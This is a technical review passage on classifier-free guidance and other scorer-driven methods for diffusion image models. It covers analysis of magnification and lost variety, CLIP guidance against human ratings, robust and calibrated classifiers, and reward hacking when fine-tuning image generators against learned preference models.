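Pfrommer and colleagues represent the quality gap in their theory of CFG by making the unconditional distribution simpler than the conditional one. In their model, the images for a prompt form several Gaussian clusters, such as foxes facing left and foxes facing right, while the unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian in the middle. All the Gaussians have the same covariance Σ, and the cluster means μ_k are equally far from the unconditional mean m, measured relative to Σ.

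These assumptions allow an exact solution for deterministic CFG:

1. The guided samples move exactly as unguided samples would if the clusters were centred at m + γ(μ_k − m) and had covariance γΣ. Whatever distinguishes a cluster from the unconditional mean is therefore magnified γ times.
2. To reproduce that magnified mixture, the sampler would have to start from noise with covariance γΣ. It actually starts from noise with covariance Σ, so the starting points lie too close to zero.
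3. The final density is the magnified mixture multiplied by a weight

W(x) = γ^(n/2) exp( −(γ − 1) ‖z(x)‖² / 2γ )

Here n is the number of dimensions, z(x) is the starting noise that leads to image x, and the length of z(x) is measured relative to Σ. The weight is largest at z = 0, so samples concentrate around the image generated from that starting point.

One of their examples has two equal clusters centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and an unconditional distribution N(0, 1). At γ = 3, magnification moves the cluster centres to −9 and 9. The pull towards the zero-noise point at 0 partly offsets this, so the median of the right-hand cluster rises from 3.0 to 8.1.

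Strong guidance cannot collapse all samples into one image, because Pfrommer and colleagues' proof implies that two samples never end up closer together than their starting noises were, again measured relative to Σ. It can still eliminate a rarer kind of image. If the two clusters in the example hold 60% and 40% of the images, solving the model gives the smaller one 31% of the samples at γ = 4 and 19% at γ = 12, and its share continues towards zero as γ increases.

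The limit also depends on the covariances being equal, which Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect the unconditional distribution to be considerably broader. In one example by Bradley and Nakkiran, the unconditional distribution has twice the variance of the class, and deterministic CFG shrinks the variance of the samples towards zero.

### Tests on image models

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on the text-to-image models Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.2-klein, and on ImageNet models they trained themselves. For each prompt or class and each guidance scale, they generated 10,000 images from the same starting noises, and they grouped the unguided images into clusters. As γ rose, samples moved away from the unconditional mean along the direction of their own cluster, with no net movement along random directions. Some of this agreement with the predictions is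 built in, because they defined each direction by where the cluster lay at γ = 12. The distributions also became lopsided towards the centre, as the weight W implies, which was a less predictable result.

They also tested which kind of image becomes more common with stronger guidance. Starting from zero noise often gave badly distorted images, so they substituted ordinary noise with only the coarse patterns removed. They then looked for prompts whose unguided images split between two kinds, such as a subject facing left or right, and had a vision-language model label 512 images per prompt at each scale. In the five prompts they feature, the kind predicted from the substitute noise became more common as γ increased, but the other kind still appeared at γ = 12. Since they chose these five for having the largest increases, the result shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

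In the model, magnification has no limit, unlike collapse. This fits the images Luo and colleagues generated with a CIFAR-10 model from matched starting noises. Colours were clearly saturated at γ = 10, and at γ = 20 patches of saturated colour hid much of the cars' shape. Two different samplers gave similar results.

### Error correction or another scorer?

If autoguidance works as Karras and colleagues say, part of the benefit of CFG comes from correcting errors that the strong network shares with a weaker one, not from recognizing the prompt. Applied too strongly, this correction would cause harm by overshooting, as in the variance example at γ = 4, without any classifier being fooled.

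But a strong and a weak model together also define a scorer. Karras and colleagues themselves describe guidance as pushing samples towards higher values of

log p_strong(x) − log p_weak(x)

and compare this to a hypothetical classifier that judges which of the two models an image came from. The ratio is a learned measure of quality, even if no program computes it, and like any such measure it can be wrong. In the variance example it is highest at x = 0, the most typical image, so pushing it hard yields typical images at the expense of all others.

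Pfrommer and colleagues' model gives a clearer example, though they do not discuss it in these terms. The true ratio p(x|c)/p(x) cannot exceed 1/p(c), because a class probability cannot exceed 1. With a coarse unconditional model, the ratio has no such limit. If one image in a thousand fits the prompt, then in the example with clusters at −3 and 3, the ratio implies a class probability of about 0.05 at x = 3 but about 200,000 at x = 8.1, the median sample under guidance at γ = 3. Guidance moves samples toward these inflated scores, far from any real data.

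Experiments with fine-tuned models suggest that such errors matter in practice. In *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) noticed that models fine-tuned for a new task often generate very poor images without a condition. They kept the fine-tuned model's conditional prediction but took the unconditional one from a general model with better unconditional samples. For Versatile Diffusion, which makes variations of a given picture, FID improved from 8.38 to 6.68 using the original base model's unconditional prediction, and to 6.29 using another general model's.

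This contradicts any simple rule that a worse reference gives better guidance. It can still fit Karras and colleagues' account if fine-tuning damages the unconditional prediction in ways it doesn't damage the conditional one. It fits the scorer account more directly, since a more accurate denominator makes a more accurate implicit classifier. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that better unconditional models might reduce the benefits of guidance, and regard this as a test of their theory. These results suggest the opposite, but the replacement models may still be coarse enough for the theory to apply.

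### The four questions

Autoguidance pushes samples approximately in the direction that increases the ratio of the strong model's density to the weak model's. In the two-dimensional example, where both networks output log-densities, the push follows the gradient of that ratio exactly at each noise level. Timestep guidance has no equally clear scorer because its direction depends on a random disturbance.

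FID is best near γ = 2, and at higher scales it worsens and colours oversaturate. Nobody seems to have measured whether the ratio keeps rising as the images get worse. Karras and colleagues judged variety and artifacts by eye and left tests with human-preference models to future work.

The effect of a perfect scorer depends on the mechanism. In autoguidance, it would compare the strong model with the real data instead of with a weaker model. In the variance example, this change leaves the resulting variances exactly the same, so the narrowing beyond γ = 2 is a Goodhart failure only in the broad sense. In Pfrommer and colleagues' model, an exact unconditional distribution would restore the ceiling on the ratio and remove this cause of the magnified features. To the extent that real unconditional denoisers are as coarse as the model assumes, those features are a Goodhart failure in the narrow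 sense.

Changing the sampler helps with some of these problems. Removing the parallel part of the difference delays oversaturation in autoguidance, as it does in CFG. It would not fix the magnification in Pfrommer and colleagues' model, because that model's tilted distribution is itself wrong. At γ = 3 its peaks are at −9 and 9, so even perfect sampling from it would produce images three times as far from the centre as the real ones.

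## GLIDE: CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance before human judges

GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, provides the closest thing to a direct comparison between CFG and guidance by a separate scorer. Nichol and colleagues guided it both ways, measured the results automatically, and then asked people to judge the images. GLIDE's main network has 3.5 billion parameters and turns a caption into a 64 × 64 pixel image, which a second diffusion model enlarges to 256 × 256.

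### What CLIP measures, and why it needs noisy images

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), the other turns a caption c into a list g(c), and the dot product f(x)·g(c) measures how well they match. CLIP is trained to give a high dot product for an image and its own caption and a low one for mismatched pairs. CLIP guidance is classifier guidance with this dot product in place of the log class probability.

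With perfect networks, CLIP guidance and CFG would be the same method. To pick the right caption for an image out of a batch, an ideal CLIP would weight each caption by p(c|x)/p(c), which equals p(x|c)/p(x) by Bayes' rule. Because it must also pick the right image for a caption, its dot product, suitably scaled, must be the logarithm of that ratio plus a constant. CFG's implicit classifier is the same ratio. Both methods therefore estimate the same quantity, and at equal strength any difference between their images comes from errors in the estimates.

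The public CLIP model was trained on clean images, but a model that guides sampling has to score noisy ones. Nichol and colleagues therefore trained new CLIP models on noisy images, with the noise level as an extra input. They compared one of these with a popular program that used the public CLIP model to guide a generator. That program needed image augmentations and extra loss terms to produce recognizable pictures. Guidance with the noise-trained model gave equal or better images without them.

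Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured the same problem with small classifiers that recognize women in photographs of celebrities. A classifier trained only on clean photographs did no better than chance less than a quarter of the way through the noising process. Its gradient also changed abruptly between neighbouring noise levels. When they used it directly to guide a generator, the updates were so large that sampling never recovered and produced no usable images. Because GLIDE's CLIP model was trained on noisy images, this crude failure is unlikely to explain GLIDE's results.

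### The CLIP score and the human verdict

Nichol and colleagues used CLIP guidance and CFG, each at a range of scales, to generate images for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. CFG offered nearly the best available trade-offs between FID and Inception Score, and between precision and recall. But CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score, which is the average scaled dot product, much further than CFG could.

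They guessed that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" and not matching the captions better. To check, they showed people pairs of 256-pixel images and asked which looked more photorealistic or which better matched the caption. They first used such comparisons to find the best scale for each method, which was 3 for CFG and 2 for CLIP guidance. They then collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted them into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

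| Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| CFG | 82.7 | 110.9 |

Only the gaps between ratings matter. A method rated D points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win. The table therefore implies these win rates:

| Comparison | Photorealism | Caption match |
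|---|---|---|
| CFG against CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |
| CFG against no guidance | 73% | 78% |
| CLIP guidance against no guidance | 52% | 69% |

People thus preferred CFG for both photorealism and caption match, which is what the CLIP score is meant to measure. But they also thought that images made with CLIP guidance matched their captions much better than unguided images, so part of the gain in CLIP score was real. The difference in photorealism between CLIP guidance and no guidance was small enough that it could be due to chance.

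### How much of the gain was exploitation?

The CLIP model that guided the images was a larger network that read noisy 64-pixel images, while a separate, public CLIP model scored the results. Half of the guide's original training mixture came from the data used for the public CLIP models, and both networks were trained with the same kind of objective. Both could therefore easily give the same images scores that were too high, which would explain why the score rose further than people's opinion did.

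This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not separate it from other explanations. An evaluator trained on separate data would have helped do that, as would a human comparison of CFG and CLIP-guided images with equal CLIP scores. The automatic scores also came from 64-pixel images, whereas people saw enlarged ones, and the enlargement may have changed the features that affected the CLIP scores.

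Another possibility is that CLIP's score has little to do with photorealism, as a second human test suggests. Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE, using CFG, with DALL-E, an older text-to-image model. When they used CLIP to select DALL-E's best candidates, GLIDE's win rate on caption match fell from 83% to 71%, so the selected images fitted their captions better. Its win rate on photorealism fell only from 91% to 89%. At a second DALL-E setting, GLIDE's win rate fell from 80% to 69% on caption match and rose from 84% to 87% on photorealism. Selection uses no gradient and optimizes only mildly, but like CLIP guidance, it improved caption match and changed realism little.

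Karras and colleagues attribute an error correction to CFG that a separate CLIP model does not provide. This may be one reason CFG made the images so much more realistic, even if CLIP and CFG estimate the same ratio. CFG's lead over CLIP guidance would then come partly from the damage done by CLIP's errors and partly from a benefit CFG gets from the denoiser's own errors, and the ratings don't show how much each contributes.

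The benefit of CFG was large enough to outweigh a difference in model size. A GLIDE model with 300 million parameters and CFG at γ = 4 rated higher than the full-size model without guidance. The ratings imply that the smaller model would win 57% of comparisons on photorealism and 64% on caption match.

CFG can also be overdone, since human judges preferred a scale of 3 to higher ones for the full model. The best FID came at 1.5, so between 1.5 and 3, FID got worse while people still saw improvement. Lost variety could explain the difference, because a person who sees one image from each method cannot notice that one method keeps producing the same image.

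### Better classifiers as guides

A more direct test of the scorer's role in ordinary classifier guidance is to keep the generator and replace the classifier. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* did this with adversarial training. For each noisy training image, the researchers searched for a small change that fooled the classifier, then trained the classifier to label the altered image correctly. On ImageNet at 128 pixels, FID improved from 2.97 to 2.85. In a survey, 40.4% of 5,018 answers favoured the images made with the new classifier, and 32.4% favoured those made with the old one.

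These comparisons used each classifier at its own best scale, 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one, so the strength of guidance changed along with the scorer. Precision and recall at equal scales give a fairer picture:

| Scale s | Ordinary classifier: precision, recall | Robust classifier: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.60 |
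| 1 | 0.80, 0.53 | 0.82, 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.46 | 0.86, 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86, 0.37 | 0.89, 0.39 |

At guidance scales of 1 and above, the robust classifier does slightly better on both measures, which stronger guidance alone would not achieve. But recall falls almost as steeply with either classifier, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain most of the lost variety.

The case for robust classifiers partly rests on a proof that ordinary training leaves a classifier's gradients undetermined. Suppose the classifier has an output h_j(x) for each class j, and add the same function g(x) to all of them. The training loss and the predictions stay the same, while the gradients of the outputs can become anything. Guidance, however, uses the gradient of the log-probability, and there g cancels:

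log p(y|x) = h_y + g − log Σ exp(h_j + g) = h_y − log Σ exp(h_j)

The proof therefore doesn't show that guidance gradients are arbitrary. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) nevertheless repeats the argument and still trains its guiding classifier adversarially.

The rapid wiggles in a classifier's output described earlier are a sounder reason for concern. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a log-probability changes it by at most 0.001, but changes its slope by up to 10. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* proves that sufficiently smooth classifiers avoid this problem. If such a classifier's probabilities have an average KL divergence of ε² from the true ones, the mean squared error of its gradient is at most of order dε in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the KL divergence 100 times smaller therefore reduces the bound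 only tenfold.

Experiments with smoother and better-calibrated classifiers fit this theory. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) guided one ImageNet generator with several classifiers. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier had a calibration error of 0.51 and gave an FID of 8.27, while a standard ResNet had an error of 0.35 and gave 7.17. Without retraining the ResNet, they smoothed it by rounding off the sharp corner in its activation function. Its calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.07 and FID from 7.17 to 6.61. Their full method also changed the weighting and timing of the gradient and reached 5.19, so how the sampler used the classifier mattered at least as much as the smoothing.

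Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, fine-tuned a guiding classifier with a penalty for miscalibration. FID improved from 6.15 to 5.94, precision rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66. Slightly stronger guidance would also raise precision and lower recall.

They were addressing a fault that is nearly the opposite of exploitation. A classifier often assigns the class a probability p near 1 while the image is still half-formed, and its gradient then vanishes, so it stops guiding the image before the details are in place. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so at 99% confidence it is only a hundredth of its maximum.

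Javid and colleagues also kept the classifier unchanged and altered the quantity that guidance increases. They subtracted a penalty that grows as the classifier's probabilities move away from a nearly uniform target. With 1,000 classes, this target gives the requested class only about 10%, so the penalty discourages guidance from making the classifier completely certain. With a ResNet-101 as the guide, the best version improved FID from 2.19 to 2.13 and recall from 0.58 to 0.60. These gains are small, and neither Javid and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report human judgements of their improvements. Together with the robust-classifier results, the two studies show that changing the scorer changes the images, but they do not establish that scorer errors cause most of the damage at high guidance scales.

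### The four questions

CLIP guidance is designed to increase a scorer's output. At each step, it computes the gradient of CLIP's score for the noisy image and adds it to the update. CFG increases a score only through its implicit classifier, and Nichol and colleagues did not measure that score.

CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score more than it improved the images. But at the guidance scale people liked best, the images were no worse than unguided ones, so the ratings don't meet the stricter standard for a Goodhart failure. They show that the CLIP score ranked CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance in the wrong order. Vaeth and colleagues found a clearer decline with their noise-trained classifier. Above a scale of about 40, the generated faces became less like real photographs of the requested class, as measured by FID, although the classifier still reliably assigned them to that class.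 In another test on larger portraits, the guiding classifier labelled over 99% of the results as women, but some were only slightly altered male faces.

If CLIP were perfect and the denoisers were exact, CLIP guidance and CFG would agree, because both would follow the same ratio. To the extent that CLIP's errors lowered the human ratings of CLIP guidance, the failure is narrow. A perfect CLIP model would not prevent the loss of variety, which even the robust classifier hardly reduced.

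A different sampler can make guidance work even with a poor scorer. Vaeth and colleagues kept the classifier that had failed on noisy images, applied it to the denoiser's current guess of the clean image, and averaged its gradients over many steps. It then achieved a better class-specific FID than the noise-trained classifier. This doesn't show that the scorer was sound, because averaging works partly by cancelling errors in its gradient. Errors that point the same way at every step would remain after averaging, and those are the ones that strong guidance can exploit.

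## Fine-tuning image models against learned reward models

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights to make all its later images score higher, whereas CLIP guidance raises the score of one image at a time and leaves the generator unchanged. In fine-tuning, the scorer is called a reward model, and many reward models are trained on people's choices between pairs of images. Training can run for thousands of steps against the same scorer, and each step can push the generator toward images that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Researchers often report reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the images get worse.

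### Two training methods and a penalty

Both methods date from 2023. DDPO trains the generator by reinforcement learning, while DRaFT passes the reward model's gradient back through the sampler.

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several images for one prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the denoising steps behind the better images more likely. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, used a recent version called GRPO, with 24 images per prompt. It weights each image by its advantage,

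A = (R − mean) / std

where R is the image's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92 give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so tiny differences that may be noise count as much as large ones. Reward hacking became slightly milder when He and colleagues left out the division.

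The gradient method calculates how the reward changes with each pixel, then how each pixel changes with the generator's weights, and adjusts the weights to raise the reward. An adversarial attacker would also make the first calculation. To save memory, DRaFT traces the gradient through only the last few sampling steps.

Either method can include a penalty for leaving the original model:

maximize E[R(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

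Here π is the fine-tuned model, π_ref is the original and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

p*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp(R(x) / β)

If the original model makes two images equally often and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other, the ideal solution makes that image 12 times as often as the other at β = 0.04, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.01. If the higher reward is a mistake, the penalty limits how strongly the generator responds to it but doesn't correct it.

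The tilted distribution that guidance targets is a special case of this formula. With π_ref = p(x|c), reward log p(c|x), and β = 1/(γ − 1), the ideal solution is proportional to p(x|c) p(c|x)^(γ − 1), so guidance at γ = 7.5 corresponds to β of about 0.15. In this idealized form, guidance and penalized fine-tuning differ only in the scorer. In practice, they also differ because CFG does not sample from the tilted distribution, even with exact denoisers.

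### Rising rewards and falling quality in GARDO

He et al. fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxy rewards. For the first, a program reads the text in the image and compares it with the requested text. The reward is 1 minus the number of edits needed per requested letter. A shop sign that reads "BAKRY" instead of "BAKERY" needs one edit for six letters and earns 0.83. The other reward, GenEval, uses object detection to check that the image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

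Neither reward assesses overall appearance, so the researchers also tracked metrics that ordinary GRPO training did not use. Among these, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 predict human preferences. The researchers measured variety as the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, using DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. In the table, the proxy is the reward used in training, and higher is better in every column.

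| Training | Steps | Proxy | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, β = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
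| GenEval, β = 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, GenEval rose by half, while HPSv3 and variety both fell by about 30%. The images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ripples along edges. The CLIP score rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4, so fit to the prompt did not suffer. An ordinary penalty at β = 0.01 protected quality and variety but left the proxy score well below the value it reached without a penalty.

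The tables mostly cover the end of each run, but one pair of results shows roughly when the measures diverged. The researchers trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a penalty of β = 0.04, and reported results after 400 and 1,200 steps. By step 400, GenEval had risen from 0.63 to 0.72 and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 11.51. By step 1,200, GenEval had reached 0.90, but HPSv3 had fallen back to 10.04 and PickScore had dropped from 22.54 to 21.96, below the original model's 22.40. Quality therefore rose and then declined despite the penalty, as in Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments.

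### A selective penalty and a reward for variety

GARDO penalizes only the images whose proxy rewards look suspiciously high. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy, then subtracts the average share that it beats on two other scorers, ImageReward and a predictor of visual appeal. If the proxy is text accuracy, an image that beats 90% of the batch on it but only 40% and 20% on the other two gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the largest differences, and this share adjusts during training.

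GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one at least every 100 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the generator changes without keeping it close to the original model. This can allow real improvements. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, the GARDO model produced ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 9% for a model with a fixed penalty of β = 0.04 and 1% for the original.

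To protect variety, GARDO measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbour in the group and multiplies positive advantages by that distance. If two images both have an advantage of 1 and lie 0.3 and 0.1 from their nearest neighbours, their new advantages are 0.3 and 0.1. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image isn't rewarded for being unusual.

On GenEval, the selective penalty and moving reference alone gave an HPSv3 score of 8.61 and a variety score of 19.98. Adding the variety term raised these to 9.27 and 24.95, while the proxy score stayed at 0.95. GARDO uses ImageReward and DINOv3 in its method, so neither is an independent measure of its results. By HPSv3 and PickScore, which are independent, the GenEval model was still slightly worse than the original.

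HPSv3 also fell with longer training under GARDO. Between steps 600 and 1,400, it dropped from 9.75 to 9.51 while the text reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96. This drop is much smaller than the one caused by unpenalized training.

### Reward ceilings and weak reward models

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed that reward hacking is caused by using the same reward target for all prompts and by reward models that predict human preferences poorly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a fast four-step model, using the gradient method and four reward models. CLIP and ICT measure how well an image fits its prompt, while HPS and HP estimate human preference.

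Ba and colleagues argue that a shared reward target can be too high for some prompts, because some have lower reward ceilings than others. Suppose the best acceptable image scores 0.95 for one prompt and 0.80 for another, and training aims for 0.95 on both. For the second prompt, the generator can reach the target only with an unacceptable image. When they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, they found that the reward ranges differed between prompts.

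But the shared target can't itself push the generator past a ceiling. The loss is a constant C minus the reward, and the constant disappears from the gradient, so training pushes equally hard whatever the target. The problem is that nothing stops training at the ceiling. Experiments also give little evidence that the shared target is to blame. With the best weighting of the four rewards and a shared target, 13.4% of the new images beat the original model's on all four. Two simple methods that used each prompt's own ceilings achieved 13.7% and 10.8%. The full method reached 17.1%, but it also matched images to targets differently and dropped reward models that caused visible damage.

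The claim about weak reward models is an assumption that the experiments only partly support. CLIP predicted human choices correctly 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88%. When all four trained the generator together, HPS caused visible damage by step 200 and CLIP by step 600. ICT and HP then continued without visible damage. But HPS failed before the less accurate CLIP, and HP also damaged images in other runs. The accuracy figures are also not entirely neutral, because ICT, HP and one of the two test sets come from earlier work by Ba and colleagues.

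A run that used only CLIP as the reward gives a clearer view of the timing. These are the changes from the original model:

| Step | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, CLIP improved with almost no loss in the preference scores, but after that both preference scores fell. The 4.38% drop in HP, about 0.03, is large because the HP scores of different images for one prompt typically vary by only about 0.001. ICT kept rising, so the images probably fit their prompts better even as people would have liked them less.

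The problem may therefore not appear in a short run. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from a diffusion model's own network, so it is more similar to CFG's implicit classifier than CLIP is. When they trained a generator against it for 150 steps, both the reward and PickScore, which they tracked separately, rose. In longer runs, they saw unwanted objects and drifting styles. Building the scorer from the same kind of network as the generator evidently doesn't prevent reward hacking.

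### Smoothing the reward model

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tested whether a smoother reward model reduces the failure. They reasoned that the generator exploits places where a tiny change to the image greatly increases the reward. Their method replaces each image's reward with approximately the lowest reward among its close neighbours:

smoothed R(x) = min R(x + δ), over all changes δ of size at most ρ

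For small ρ, the smoothed reward is roughly R(x) − ρ‖∇R(x)‖. Suppose two images have rewards of 0.30 and 0.29, with gradient norms of 5 and 1. At ρ = 0.01, their smoothed rewards are 0.25 and 0.28, so the image with the larger gradient now ranks lower. Unlike the robust classifiers used for guidance, the reward model needs no retraining.

The method also looks for small changes to the generator's weights that lower the reward, and trains the generator to score well despite them. Unlike smoothing over images, which changes the scorer, this changes how training uses it. In the table, Stable Diffusion 1.5 is trained on the preference model HPSv2, and the other two scores are independent. AlignProp is a variant of DRaFT that backpropagates through a random number of sampling steps. The smoothed versions use both image smoothing and weight changes.

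| Training | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT, smoothed | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, smoothed | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Kim and Sim describe the ordinary runs as mild reward hacking, but the table shows little of it. Only AlignProp's PickScore fell below that of the original model. With smoothing, HPSv2 rose further even though it was no longer the exact target. Stopping exploitation would more likely slow the rise in the trained score while improving the others. All three scores improved, so smoothing may simply have made training more effective.

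For DRaFT, smoothing over images alone raised PickScore from 20.67 to 20.82, and perturbing the weights alone raised it to 20.78. Changing the scorer alone therefore helped slightly. A survey of 17 people also supports the combined method, but Kim and Sim consider the survey too small for firm conclusions.

During a DRaFT run, the steepness of the reward correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits the proposed explanation but does not establish it, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

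### The overlap in appearance

Hacked images can look very much like strongly guided ones. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Less, Achieve More*, describe higher contrast, sharper but distorted features and less variety. Ba and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the damage from each of their reward models:

| Reward model | Typical damage |
|---|---|
| CLIP | Pixelated texture, lost detail |
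| ICT | Overly smooth transitions, little depth |
| HPS | Oversaturated colours, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes |
| HP | Oversaturated colour transitions, damaged edges |

Several of these symptoms also occur at high guidance, so they aren't enough to tell whether guidance or reward hacking caused them. Fine-tuning against a preference model that favours strongly guided images could make the results look even more like those of high guidance.

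Other artifacts of reward fine-tuning, such as stripes and pixelation, are not typical of CFG. When He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the image model added unnecessary details, whereas strong guidance tends to simplify compositions. Ba and colleagues found that each reward model caused similar damage under several training methods. This is good evidence that the reward model influences the kind of damage, although it comes from inspecting images rather than from a blind test.

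Reward hacking and CFG may also cause damage at different denoising steps. Yan and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse when training covers the last steps, where the structure is already stable and the generator overfits small details. CFG does most of its harm at high noise levels, near the start of sampling. If they are right, it would help to test which steps cause the damage rather than rely on how the images look.

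### Was guidance switched on?

Fine-tuned models usually still sample with CFG, and CFG could cause some of the damage that researchers attribute to the reward. Guidance can also magnify the changes from fine-tuning. If training shifts a pixel's conditional prediction by 0.02 and leaves the unconditional one alone, the guided prediction shifts by 0.15 at γ = 7.5. If training shifts both by 0.02, the guided prediction shifts by only 0.02.

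The experiments used different settings:

- Ba and colleagues set the CFG weight to 0, which by the usual convention for such fast models turns guidance off.
- Kim and Sim used the default scale of each generator, from 3.5 for FLUX.1-dev to 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.
- He and colleagues do not report a guidance scale, so CFG may have contributed to the damage in their images.

The results from Ba and colleagues are therefore the most useful for separating the two failures. HPS and HP produced oversaturated colours without CFG during sampling, while images from the original Turbo model, the undamaged baseline, did not have the same defects. Fast models often learn to imitate a slower model, so their weights may already include the effects of guidance, but the comparison with the baseline indicates that reward training can cause oversaturation without any guidance at sampling time.

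None of these three studies compared the same reward training with and without CFG, so it remains unclear how much guidance adds to the damage.

### The four questions

Fine-tuning plainly climbs a scorer, whether or not it uses the reward's gradient.

The proxy score can also rise while the samples get worse. In the unpenalized GenEval run, the proxy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 while PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 all fell below their starting values, which meets the stricter standard for overoptimization. However, these three scorers are themselves learned models. Ba and colleagues found that human raters preferred images from the full method over those from HPS-only training in 74% of comparisons. But the raters did not compare HPS-only images with the original model's, so this result doesn't show that HPS-only training made the images worse than they were at the start.

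Whether a perfect scorer would help depends on what it measures. People would prefer the images that a perfect preference model scored higher, so a loss of quality under an imperfect one is a Goodhart failure in the narrow sense, like the faulty scorer in the one-dimensional example. But a perfect text reader would still give full marks to a correctly spelled sign in an ugly picture. The damage from the text and GenEval rewards may come largely from what they leave out, which would make it a Goodhart failure only in the broad sense. GARDO's best measurements are of this less clear-cut kind of failure.

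A perfect scorer would not guarantee variety either. He et al. trained a small diffusion model on points in several clusters, using a reward they defined exactly. With a weak penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning still lost some of the high-reward clusters. They saw a similar pattern in images when they combined GARDO with the other reinforcement learning algorithm. The HPSv3 quality score rose from 9.70 to 12.17, but variety fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57.

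Changing the training procedure can avoid much of the damage without lowering the proxy score. GARDO and unpenalized GRPO both reached 0.95 on GenEval, but HPSv3 was 9.27 with GARDO and 6.73 without it. GARDO changes more than the procedure, because it uses two additional scorers to decide which images to penalize. The variety term is a cleaner test because it adds no judgement of quality. It raised variety above the original model's level at the same GenEval score, so in that experiment a high reward did not require a loss of variety.

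## Preference models that reward high guidance scales

Researchers use preference models to evaluate image generators as well as to train them. He and colleagues used PickScore and HPSv3 to check their fine-tuned generators, and others use such models to compare guidance methods or choose a guidance scale. *Guidance Matters* (2026), presented at ICLR, reports that common preference models give images higher scores as γ rises, even when the colours are visibly oversaturated. People who rely on these scores could therefore choose more guidance, which would make the artifacts worse.

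### Scores at higher guidance scales

The paper's opening example is a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, made with Stable Diffusion XL at four guidance scales. Its HPSv2 score is 31.45 at γ = 5.5, 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. Two thirds of the rise comes before γ = 10. After 15, the score barely rises, but it doesn't drop in response to the damage to the image either.

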